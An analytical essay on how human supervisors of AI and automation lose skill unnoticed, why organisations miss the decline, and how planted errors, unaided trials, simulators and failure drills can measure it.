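There is a strong case that the firm's mistake was removing the program. It had worked almost perfectly for seven years, and the known harm began only after the firm removed it. The accounting manager told the researchers that outsourced accounting had thin profit margins, and that the time spent doing fixed assets by hand nearly wiped them out. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that he still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. The vendor also had the knowledge the accountants lacked, and the firm could pay for it when necessary.

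Even if the firm had kept the program, it would still have had reasons to keep the skill. It would have depended increasingly on one supplier, which could have raised its prices or gone out of business. If the supplier had misread a change in the law, the same error could have reached every client without anyone at the firm recognising it. The accountants would also have remained liable. According to the 2018 paper, misconduct in tax reporting can lead to a higher tax bill for the company or, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

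The firm could have kept the program and had just two or three accountants stay expert by working through a few clients' accounts by hand each year. Suppose this took 30 working days a year and saved 400 days of relearning and repairs if the firm ever lost the program. The practice would save time on average if the chance of losing the program in a given year were above 7.5%, even without counting any errors the accountants caught. These numbers are invented, but the firm could have made its own estimates. In an interview for *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact* (Athow, 2025), Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, similarly suggests that companies consider how likely they are to lose a tool suddenly and whether their own decisions could cause this.

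The firm's own managers decided to remove the program and chose a new system, assuming that their staff could still do the work. If they had known about the loss of skill, accepting it could have been reasonable, because they could have kept the program or trained the accountants before switching it off.

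## Why workers do not report the decline and managers do not look for it

After seven years of good reports, the accounting firm's managers believed that their staff could manage without the program. This fits the fourth step of the argument, that organisations act on the frequent results they measure, but it doesn't explain why nobody looked further. Perhaps nobody knew that the skill was declining, or perhaps the workers knew and had reasons to keep quiet. In other organisations, managers may know about the loss and think the gain justifies it. These explanations call for different remedies, since telling managers about a decline helps only if they don't already know, and asking workers helps only if they know and can safely answer honestly.

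### Workers who cannot tell that they are getting worse

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that people who use AI may get no warning that their skills are declining. Someone who gives up the piano for ten years expects to play badly when she returns to it, but people who use AI go on doing the task and give up only some of the thinking. If an AI assistant now chooses a surgeon's technique and guides her through the anatomy, she can't tell from her successful operations whether she could still do those things herself. She still operates every week and her operations still go well, so she has good reason to believe she is as capable as ever.

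Beginners have even less evidence to judge themselves by, because they have no earlier skill to compare with. Macnamara and colleagues expect some of them to overestimate how well they understand the task. A trainee might also think she has considered every possibility when she has considered only the ones the AI offered.

This argument is theoretical. Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, and relied on studies of older automation, such as Casner's tests of airline pilots. There is better evidence on whether programmers can judge how AI affects their speed.

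*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 246 tasks done by 16 developers, who had worked on the software projects involved for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

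The developers had reported their own task times. They evidently had a reasonable idea of how long they spent, but were wrong about the difference AI had made. That difference is hard to judge because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. A supervisor has the same difficulty judging how she would do with the automation switched off.

Developers who now say AI makes them faster may well be right. METR (2026), the organisation behind the first experiment, began another in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten developers who returned took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

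Their estimates of the size of the gain may still be too high. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

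People who misjudge their speed may still notice that they have lost a skill. Some dosimetrists in Ehsan and colleagues' hospital study reported losing skill, but they had years of manual planning to compare themselves with. People who never work without AI seem more likely to miss a decline, and there may be more of them in future. Some developers refused to join METR's later experiment because they would have had to do part of their work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer pilot in which everyone used AI and only the model varied. That design can measure the benefit of a better model, but not how well people work without AI.

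### Near misses that look like successes

Managers might learn about a decline from errors that almost caused harm, but people tend to treat such near misses as successes. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people, including NASA staff, to judge a fictional manager who ran an unmanned spacecraft mission and skipped some checks because time was short. The mission went smoothly in one version, survived a design flaw only by luck in another, and failed because of the same flaw in a third. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and well above the one whose mission failed, even though all three had made the same decisions.

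Suppose an accountant signs a tax report containing an outdated rate, and the client happens to spot it the day before the deadline. The firm corrects the report and files it on time. Its manager could conclude that the accountant can no longer catch this kind of error or, more comfortably, that the firm's checks work because somebody caught it. The second conclusion would be reasonable if clients always checked their reports, but it would be wrong if the firm was just lucky that this client was curious that day.

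Near misses can falsely reassure people, but in later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people become more cautious when it is obvious how close the harm came. A manager who reads that the client prevented a €40,000 penalty is therefore more likely to act than one who reads that staff corrected an error before filing. Because serious failures of supervision are rare, near misses may be most of the evidence a manager gets.

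### Managers who learn from early results

Even managers who study their results carefully can learn the wrong lesson if the benefits of a change arrive before the harm. In *The Myopia of Learning* (1993), Daniel Levinthal and James March argued that organisations learn mainly from what is close to them and from what has worked, and so tend to neglect the distant future, effects elsewhere, and failures. A department that saves money by ending manual practice sees the saving this quarter, but the harm may appear years later and may fall on another department.

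Hazhir Rahmandad and Nelson Repenning describe a related pattern in *Capability Erosion Dynamics* (2016), a study of two software organisations whose capabilities diverged although they worked in similar settings. They built a computer simulation based on what they learned. In it, a manager who doesn't know the best workload gives the staff a little more to do. Output rises because people spend more time on current projects and less on maintaining their capabilities, so the manager concludes that the change worked and adds more. By the time weakened capabilities reduce output, the organisation is already overloaded. Rahmandad and Repenning call this the adaptation trap, and the simulated managers fall into it while sincerely trying to find the right workload.

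The lesson applies to AI even if neither organisation used it, because AI can produce the same delay. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which more AI assistance can reduce productivity in the long run. Workers choose how much effort to make. Effort increases their current output and their chance of gaining skill, but they consider only the immediate benefit. Skills also fade at a constant rate. At a given skill level, better AI never reduces output, but it does reduce effort, so fewer people become or remain skilled.

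A simple version of the model has only beginners and experts. Beginners always produce 100 units, because they use any extra help to reduce their effort. Experts make no effort at these levels of assistance, and produce 4 more units each time the AI improves by one step. Beginners become experts at a rate of 0.1 plus their effort, and experts become beginners again at a rate of 2. The numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the model's rules.

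| AI assistance | Beginner's effort | Long-run share of experts | Output per expert | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 61% | 108 | 104.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 51% | 112 | 106.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 35% | 116 | 105.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 5% | 120 | 101.0 |

Experts produce more in every row, but average output falls after the second because there are so few of them left.

Suppose a manager raises the level of assistance from 8 to 10. On the first day, 51% of the staff are still experts and each now produces 120, so average output rises from 106.1 to 110.2 and the manager reports a 4% gain. As experts lose their skill and few beginners replace them, the average falls to 101.0, about 5% below the original 106.1.

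Aouad and colleagues prove that output falls in this way under two conditions. One is that skills fade fast enough. If experts hardly ever lost their skill, nearly everyone would end up an expert and better AI would simply raise output. The other is that extra assistance slows learning by a larger percentage than it increases the advantage of being skilled. With two levels of skill, let a be the level of AI assistance, λ the rate at which beginners become experts, and G the extra output of an expert. The condition is then:

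−(1/λ) × dλ/da > (1/G) × dG/da

Both sides are calculated at the point where beginners are about to stop making any effort. In the example, λ is 0.1 at that point and falls by 1 for each unit of assistance, so the left side is 1/0.1 = 10. G is 20 and rises by 4 for each unit, so the right side is 4/20 = 0.2.

Aouad and colleagues think the effect is more likely for newly acquired and advanced skills than for basic ones that people seldom forget. They also report that output can fall even when workers consider their future skill. The model shows that such a fall is possible, but not that any particular company has suffered one. In the model, unlike in the accounting case, the loss of skill eventually appears in the productivity figures. A manager who saw output drop two years after introducing the tool might still blame something more recent.

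### Rewards for what the organisation can count

Workers may know that they are losing a skill and have no reason to say so. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard account of how pay can produce this result. In their model, a worker has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the others.

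A hypothetical supervisor works 40 hours a week and clears ten reports an hour. Her manager asks her to spend four of those hours working through cases by hand, to stay in practice. On a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to refuse. The company then offers her €2 for every report she clears. Each hour of practice now costs her €20, so she drops it without telling her manager, and her output rises from 360 reports a week to 400.

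Her manager sees an 11% improvement. But suppose an hour spent clearing reports is worth €25 to the company, and an hour of practice is worth €30 because it will help her catch errors later. By spending four hours a week on reports instead of practice, she gains the company €100 and loses it €120, leaving it €20 worse off before it pays the bonus.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer should sometimes pay less for measured results, or pay only a fixed salary. This works only if people will do some of the unmeasured task without extra pay. Staff at the accounting firm largely ignored the optional training, so removing a bonus may not be enough.

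An employer can also try to measure the neglected task. France's data protection authority makes its managers assess how well employees challenge AI outputs, according to the consultancy BCG. But BCG also reports that leaders at the software company Salesforce found that introducing new evaluation methods alongside new technology made employees anxious and distorted their performance.

Accounting rules give managers a similar incentive. Under IAS 38, the international standard on intangible assets, a company must record training as an expense straight away, and it usually can't list its employees' skills as an asset. By contrast, it can spread the cost of a €50,000 machine over the years it expects to use it. If the company cancels €50,000 of training, this year's profit before tax rises by €50,000 and the balance sheet shows no loss of skill. A manager can therefore look better for cancelling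 training even when they know what it was for.

Some employees also have reason to fear speaking up. IBM (2026) surveyed 8,800 employees and 1,500 chief human resources officers between April and June. Of the employees, 43% said they got the blame when something went wrong with AI, and 41% of the HR officers thought employees might not feel safe challenging or overriding it. *The Human Impact of AI* (Nair, 2026), written by IBM's chief talent officer, describes another IBM study in which more than half of employees said people failed to challenge AI when they should. These answers concern the AI's mistakes, and employees would presumably find it even harder to admit that they can no longer recognise those mistakes.

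Workers do sometimes speak up. The hospital physicist argued for time to practise manual planning, and an administrator gave a discouraging answer. Staff can also benefit from discussing the risk, like the team that used the AI tool's records to argue against job cuts. A manager therefore can't assume that silence means all is well, or that every complaint about lost skill is accurate.

Software engineers have been fairly candid in surveys. Inc. Russia reports that in the code review survey described earlier, 82% of respondents said staff still checked most or all AI-written code by hand. But 58% said they understood only the code's general purpose, and 24% said their companies didn't measure how effective the reviews were. An engineer at one of these companies could tell a researcher how little of the code she understands, but her employer would have no data showing the problem.

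### Managers who accept the loss

Letting a skill decline can also be sensible. Suppose it costs €80,000 a year to keep a team in practice, and each year there is a 5% chance of a failure that would cost €1 million more if the team had lost its skill. The expected loss from having no practice is €50,000 a year, so a manager who cancels it saves the company €30,000 a year on average, and a failure soon afterwards would not prove that her decision was wrong.

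Gan and Gan's model includes managers who reason this way. Aouad and colleagues mention another recent model, in which a company pays a worker who has access to AI, and the most profitable arrangement can reduce long-term skill. The company does not need to overlook anything in either model.

But a choice that makes sense for a manager can be bad for the company. If practice cost only €30,000 a year in the example above, the company should keep it. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years would still have an 86% chance of leaving before the failure occurred. Cancelling the practice would improve her budget every year, and her successor would probably face the consequences. Someone who saw only the decision to cancel couldn't tell whether she had considered the company's interests or her own.

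A company that has knowingly accepted the loss ought to have some record of its reasoning, such as an estimate of what a failure would cost or a contract with outside experts. It should also avoid decisions that depend on the skill it has given up. The accounting firm made such a decision when it switched off its program.

BCG surveyed 70 senior leaders and found that half already saw their organisations losing skills. Yet only one in ten companies had a strategy for the whole organisation or had started targeted initiatives, and a third had never explicitly discussed the risk. The lack of a strategy doesn't prove neglect, because a company could discuss the risk and decide to do nothing, but companies that never discussed it are less likely to have made a considered choice. The sample is small, and BCG sells advice on this sort of problem.

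### General worry and knowledge of a particular team

Concern about skills is now too common for organisations to be simply unaware of the risk. In IBM's survey, 60% of employees worried that AI was eroding their skills. Three-quarters of those employees, or about 45% of all employees surveyed, said the erosion had already begun. Among personnel chiefs, 46% named skill erosion as a top concern. Fair Play Talks reports that in another 2026 survey, 39% of 2,500 employees and IT leaders said overdependence on AI was weakening their skills.

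IBM has a commercial interest in these results because it sells AI systems and advice on introducing them. HCAMag's *Why CEOs expect the CHRO's influence to grow* quotes a partner at IBM Consulting who leads its human resources technology offering. In its announcement, IBM argues that personnel chiefs should have more influence over AI, a conclusion likely to please both its potential clients and the executives it surveyed. This does not make the answers false, but an independent surveyor might have asked different questions.

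A more basic limitation is that managers can worry about skills in general without knowing about a particular decline. A personnel chief can believe that AI is eroding critical thinking across the workforce and have no idea whether the eight people who check tax reports can still recognise an outdated rate. The employees' answers do not measure lost skill either. Some may have read about deskilling and assumed it applied to them, while others may have lost a skill without noticing, as Macnamara and colleagues suggest. In the study that Nair describes, 93% of executives said AI had made performance significantly harder to evaluate, so many of them could be worried about skills and still unable to say which teams had a problem.

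General worry can also lead to the wrong response. People Matters, reporting on the same IBM survey, says 80% of organisations have plans to retrain staff to use AI. It adds that IBM distinguishes a skills gap, where people need to learn something new, from erosion, where they stop practising something they already know. Teaching the tax accountants to write better instructions for their software would help with the gap, but they could still forget how to calculate depreciation. Personnel chiefs who understand this may not be able to say so, since 46% of organisations don't involve them in defining their AI strategy.

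To find out why a particular decline went unreported, an organisation could ask supervisors to predict how many errors they would catch in a test. It would ask once in private, with a reward for accuracy, and once in a form their manager will read. It would also ask the manager to predict the team's result, and then compare all three predictions with the actual result.

| If the team has declined and... | Workers' private predictions | Predictions they give their manager | Manager's prediction |
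|---|---|---|---|
| nobody knows | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| workers know but keep quiet | About right | Too high | Too high |
| the manager knows and accepts it | Could be either | Could be either | About right |

The manager's reaction to the result would also help show whether she already knew about the decline. If she had knowingly accepted it, she would have little reason to change anything unless the result was worse than she expected, whereas a manager who had been unaware of it might restore practice or reduce the team's responsibilities. A manager who predicted the result accurately may still not approve of the decline, because she may have asked for money to fix it and not received it. The organisation would have to check whether anyone had made such a request.

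The three explanations can also apply to different people in the same organisation. At the accounting firm, Amy knew that she had stopped following the training sessions, but Carol, who ran the unit, did not know how little her staff understood. Becker and colleagues compared people's beliefs about their speed with measurements of it. Neither the accounting study nor the hospital study made this comparison for skills, so it is unclear how much of the decline people recognised, even when they noticed it.

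## Testing supervisors directly

An organisation needs a test with known answers to compare what supervisors predict with what they can do. It can plant errors in the work, switch off the automation for part of it, examine people in a simulator, or stage a failure. Airports, breast-screening services and nuclear plants were using some of these methods to test their staff long before AI became a concern.

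### Fictional guns in real luggage

A planted error is a mistake that an organisation deliberately inserts into the work to see whether the supervisor finds it. Because the organisation knows how many errors it planted, it can calculate the catch rate, c, which it can't get from ordinary records. Airports do this on a large scale. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that new US baggage scanners would randomly show security staff images of guns and other threats that weren't there.

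In threat image projection, the scanner adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, she looks at the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff examine the bag. European rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate, the share of fictional threats they catch, falls below a threshold.

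*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fictional threats also caught more real ones. A screener one standard deviation above average on the fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

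Real threats were harder to catch, however. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of fictional threats probably won't catch 90% of real ones. This may be partly because some fictional threats look wrong. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that about a third contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags, so an airport could make its test much more realistic by projecting threats onto bags instead of loose items.

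The average hit rate at Buser's airport rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. An organisation can distinguish these explanations by adding new errors that are as hard to spot as the old ones. If people do much worse on the new errors, they have learned to recognise the old ones.

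Planted errors can also be too easy, or of the wrong kind. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, and almost all of them caught more of the blatant planted errors than the subtle ones. A catch rate means little unless the organisation also records how hard the errors were. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. People may also find missing information hard to notice, so a test for accountants should include an asset missing from a report as well as a wrong figure.

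Automation makes some errors that nobody would think to plant. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that searches a database to find how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. It answers 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago. A tester would have to know about the column to plant this error. The automation's known past mistakes are probably the best source of realistic errors, although they exclude any that nobody has noticed yet.

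Unlike a fictional gun, a planted error could also do harm, because a mistake in a tax report could reach the client. A firm can avoid this by planting errors only in copies of old reports that its filing system blocks from being sent. If it uses live work, it needs a log of every planted error and a program that restores the right figure before the report goes out, whether or not the accountant noticed the error.

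### Mammograms with known answers

All staff who read mammograms for Britain's breast-screening programme must take part in PERFORMS, a more conventional test that Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*. Twice a year, the scheme offers readers a set of 60 mammograms, a mixture of difficult cancers, harmless abnormalities and healthy breasts. Readers decide which women they would recall for more tests, and the organisers compare their decisions with the known answers.

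The scheme can show how far new staff lag behind experienced staff. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, reported that 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers in one set, compared with 86% for 726 experienced readers. The scheme can also identify individuals who need help, whom a group average could easily hide. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025), in *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, found that 2.7% of readers in an international screening trial detected extremely few cancers when they took the test.

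Readers know when they are taking PERFORMS, and they may try less hard than they do at work. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already assessed in the clinic, and on average they did worse than they had the first time. Perhaps they concentrated less when no patient depended on the answer. A test score is therefore an unreliable guide to someone's exact catch rate at work. It is more useful for comparing the same people from year to year, because any difference in effort between the test and the clinic should matter less if it stays about the same.

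PERFORMS measures unaided performance, but a screening service could adapt it to test supervision. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested an AI system on 600 PERFORMS cases that people had already read. A service that did the same would know which cases the AI got wrong. It could then show readers those cases with the AI's answers attached, mixed with cases the AI got right, and count how often the readers overruled the AI.

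### How many errors to plant

Suppose the invoice company plants 50 errors that are equally hard to catch. Supervisors with a 90% catch rate would find about 45 of them, and supervisors with a 60% catch rate about 30. Luck changes these numbers a little. If the company plants n errors, the standard deviation of the number caught is:

√(n × c × (1 − c))

The standard deviation of the number of errors found is 2.1 for the better supervisors and 3.5 for the weaker ones, so a gap of 15 is very unlikely to be chance. The better supervisors would find 30 or fewer of the 50 errors about once in 40 million tests. If the company investigated whenever its supervisors found 38 or fewer, it would wrongly suspect the better ones in about 0.3% of tests and overlook the weaker ones in about 0.6%. If it waited for serious errors to occur naturally, at six a year, it would need more than eight years to collect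 50.

Smaller declines are harder to detect. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, the same rule would miss the decline about 70% of the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, the company would need to plant about 200 errors before the decline and another 200 after it.

Fifty errors are also too few to measure individuals well. If ten people share them, each gets five. Someone with a 90% catch rate has a 59% chance of finding all five, and someone with a 60% catch rate has an 8% chance. Disciplining everyone who missed one would therefore punish many of the best staff.

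At the airport, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictional threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. If a low score has consequences for the screener, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 threats. A reliability of 0.9 took 481, but the average screener saw only 345 in six months. So many threats were needed because the screeners were fairly similar. Ranking a person who catches 86% above one who catches 84% takes much more evidence than noticing that a team has fallen from 90% to 60%.

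The company must also decide how rare to make the errors. If it hides 50 in live work at a rate of 2%, the supervisors check 2,500 invoices, most of which they would have checked anyway. If it uses copies, checking 2,500 at six minutes each takes 250 extra hours. A batch of 100 copies with 50 errors would take only ten hours, but people notice common targets more easily than rare ones, so the result would probably overstate how well the supervisors catch errors in their normal work.

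### False alarms and d′

A supervisor can catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The company therefore needs to know both her hit rate (the share of wrong items she flags) and her false-alarm rate (the share of correct items she flags). Litvak counted only the errors that AI reviewers caught, so his results can't show whether the best system was better at telling errors from correct work or just flagged more items.

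The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. 80% lies to the left of a point 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, so z(80%) is 0.84. Similarly, z(5%) is −1.64.

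The formula is based on the idea that every invoice looks suspicious to the supervisor to some degree, and that wrong ones look more suspicious on average. She flags any invoice that seems suspicious enough. If she becomes more cautious, she flags more wrong invoices and more correct ones, but is no better at telling them apart. Her d′ measures how different the two kinds look to her, however suspicious an invoice must seem before she flags it. A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell them apart.

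Suppose two reviewers each check 10,000 invoices, of which 200 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Errors caught | Correct invoices flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 5% | 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.5 | 160 | 490 |
| Ben | 90% | 40% | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.5 | 180 | 3,920 |

Ben catches 20 more errors than Anna, so a test that counted only caught errors would rank him higher. He also flags 3,430 more correct invoices, which adds 343 hours of work if each false alarm takes six minutes to settle. If he flagged correct invoices as rarely as Anna does, he would catch only about 46% of the errors.

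Experienced mammogram readers also do better than new ones by this measure. The average rates Chen reports give a d′ of about 2.1 for experienced readers and 1.7 for new ones. Her text contradicts her figures on which group raised more false alarms, but the experienced readers do better either way.

Training can lead people to catch more problems but also raise more false alarms. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read a training set with immediate feedback and then a second set. Their sensitivity, or hit rate, was 11.4% higher on the second set, but they also raised more false alarms. One measure of how well they separated cancer from healthy tissue fell by 5.4%, while another, which also depends on whether they marked the right spot, rose by 11%. The two sets contained different cases, so the training may not have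 caused all of these changes. Still, a manager who saw only the sensitivity figures would have missed the increase in false alarms.

PERFORMS has also tried to reduce false alarms. In October 2021 it offered readers an optional set designed to help them recognise features that don't require a recall. Chen and colleagues compared 317 readers' results on the regular sets before and after the optional one, and found that the readers recalled significantly fewer women afterwards. This is an improvement if they still found as many cancers, so a service has to look at both recall and cancer detection rates.

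The index assumes that suspicion follows the same bell-shaped pattern for correct and wrong items, and the formula gives no usable value if someone catches everything or never raises a false alarm. It also doesn't reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. A hospital might reasonably prefer Ben to Anna if a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm wasted only six minutes.

### Switching the automation off

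In an unaided trial, the organisation switches off the automation for a random share of the work, such as one case in twenty, to estimate how well people do the task without it. It then compares the results with those from earlier unaided trials to see whether people have lost skill. Comparing them with aided work from the same period would show only how much the automation helps.

After a person accepts a case, the software should choose at random whether they do it alone. If staff can decide, they may choose easy cases. Some developers in METR's experiment similarly withheld tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

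Hospitals have come closest to this in the colonoscopy studies, where unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies in each period it compares. A doctor who did 500 colonoscopies a year, with the AI off for a tenth of them, would take about 16 years to reach that number. A hospital can therefore use this kind of trial to assess its doctors as a group, but it is almost useless for judging an individual doctor.

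A more serious objection is that switching off a useful tool may harm people. If AI raises adenoma detection from 37% to 45% of patients, as trials suggest, a hospital that turns it off for 100 patients will leave about eight with adenomas that doctors would otherwise have found. No hospital should accept that harm just to measure how well its doctors perform without the tool.

The harm is often avoidable, because the organisation can delay the machine's answer instead of withholding it. An accountant can calculate depreciation and record her figure before the program shows its own. Her figure counts as the unaided result, and the client benefits from both. This is harder during a live colonoscopy, but a colleague could watch the AI's display and point out anything the doctor had missed before the procedure ended. However, people may try less hard if they know that help is coming. Testing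 supervisors on old cases avoids the risk to patients and clients altogether, but takes extra time.

Even a perfect unaided trial wouldn't show whether the accountant would question a neatly formatted report that had calculated the depreciation wrongly.

### Examining people in simulators

Some emergencies are too dangerous or too rare to test people on at work, so nuclear plants and airlines use simulators to estimate how well an individual or a crew would diagnose a fault and take control. One set of US rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires nuclear plants to give every operator a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months. Anyone who fails must stop operating the reactor until they have retrained and passed a retest.

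These examinations have uncovered serious weaknesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 90-54* (1990) reported on 79 facilities, where operators took written papers, carried out individual tasks and dealt with simulated emergencies as a crew. The regulator rated 10 of the training programmes unsatisfactory, usually because at least a quarter of the operators had failed some part. At the Brunswick plant, three of the four crews lost control of important conditions in the simulated reactor. In an exercise where the reactor failed to shut down, two crews let in cold water too fast, which caused an unacceptable rise in power. Brunswick's was the only one of the 10 failing programmes that an industry body had accredited before the examination.

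The examination also tested managers' assumptions. At Browns Ferry, the people who normally filled the senior shift position were generally weak at directing the emergency procedures. Elsewhere, some crews' performance changed dramatically when a different senior operator took charge. A plant that tested each crew only in its usual roles would have missed that change. But the results don't show that anyone had got worse, because the notice doesn't compare the operators with their earlier scores.

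Simulator results can mislead if the examiner helps. One evaluator at Browns Ferry turned on the lights, found the procedures for the operator and asked leading questions. At Turkey Point, the practice exercises were so easy that operators struggled with the NRC's harder ones. The NRC also found that several plants had designed their training around its examination, which concentrated on severe emergencies. It feared that operators would lose the ability to handle more likely problems, particularly after long periods of steady running.

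According to the Federal Register (1994), the US government's official journal, examiners from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the plants' own evaluators independently judged the same crews in a pilot scheme and agreed. The NRC then moved to drop its rule that every operator must pass an examination it administered itself. This saved duplication, but a plant that marks its own staff has an incentive to pass them, so a regulator would be wise to keep checking a sample of the results. Testing can also put safety at risk. According to an NRC chronology, the agency once suspended all its requalification examinations because of their potential impact on plant safety, and then redesigned them.

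Airline pilots also have recurrent simulator checks, usually once or twice a year. Both copilots of Air France 447 had passed theirs and had recently done an exercise on unreliable airspeed. A pilot who knows which fault is coming doesn't have to diagnose it and only has to follow the procedure. To test whether pilots can recognise the fault, the airline would have to insert it without warning into a session about something else.

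### Rehearsing failures

Software companies often practise handling outages by causing them. Netflix, for example, built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random during working hours. In a more elaborate drill, a few organisers disable part of a system, or pretend to, while the engineers on duty try to restore it. The organisers agree in advance when they will stop the exercise to protect customers.

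A failure drill estimates how long an organisation takes to notice a problem and recover from it. Unlike most examinations, it tests passwords, instructions and phone numbers along with people's skill. An excellent engineer can fail because she lacks permission to restart a server, and good instructions can help a mediocre one succeed. A drill is therefore a realistic test of the organisation but a poor measure of individual competence. The evidence that drills predict performance in real outages is also weaker than the evidence for airport tests, because much of it comes from companies' accounts of their own exercises.

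Drills can give false comfort if the most skilled people are there to help. A team that knows the date can make sure they are on duty. The accounting firm in Finland might have learned little from switching off its fixed-asset program for a week if the key user had been there to answer every question. It would have learned more by sending the key user home and asking the rest of the team to complete a difficult client's report.

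Switching a server off also tests the kind of failure that is easiest to notice. Automation that keeps running but gives wrong answers is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. A company can rehearse this by giving a test copy of its tax software last year's depreciation rates and measuring how long staff take to notice the error, find the cause and identify every affected client. A drill like this combines an outage exercise with planted errors, and comes closest to testing all the skills that supervision requires.

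### Telling lost skill from inattention

A supervisor may catch few errors because she has lost skill or because she isn't paying attention. The best way to tell which is to give her equally difficult planted errors under different conditions. Some are hidden in her normal work. For others, the tester tells her that the batch contains errors and asks her to find them, first in the usual time and then with as much time as she wants. The three accountants who all signed the same wrong report would get different results on these tests.

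| Accountant | Hidden errors | Told to look, usual time | Told to look, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who stopped reading the reports | Misses them | Finds them | Finds them |
| Careful newcomer who never learned the rules | Misses them | Misses them | Misses them |
| Expert with too many reports | Misses them | Misses many | Finds them |

Few people will fit one row exactly. An experienced accountant who used to find 90% of both hidden and announced errors, but now finds 60% of hidden ones and 75% of announced ones, has probably lost some skill as well as some attention. Without the earlier result, nobody could tell whether she had lost the skill or never had it.

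False alarms matter here too, because people who expect errors flag more correct work as well as more errors. Suppose someone's hit rate rises from 60% to 80% when she knows there are errors to find, but her false-alarm rate also rises from 2% to 7%. Her d′ is about 2.3 both times. She has become more willing to flag things but no better at telling errors from correct work, so the higher hit rate isn't evidence that she had been inattentive. The tester should also ask her to explain and correct each error, since noticing errors is only the first part of supervision.

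Changes within a single shift can also help distinguish lapses of attention from loss of skill. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners whose hit rate on fictional threats began to fall after ten minutes when they were busy, dropping by 2% and then declining faster as the shift went on. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget what a gun looks like, so this was almost certainly a lapse of attention.

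Absurd errors test attention and almost nothing else. Axon, a police supplier, sells Draft One, an AI program that writes police reports from body-camera recordings. Stanley (2024) explains in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* that a force can set it to insert silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. An officer who leaves such a sentence in hasn't read the report, but one who removes it has read at least that sentence and might still miss a plausible mistake about who threatened whom.

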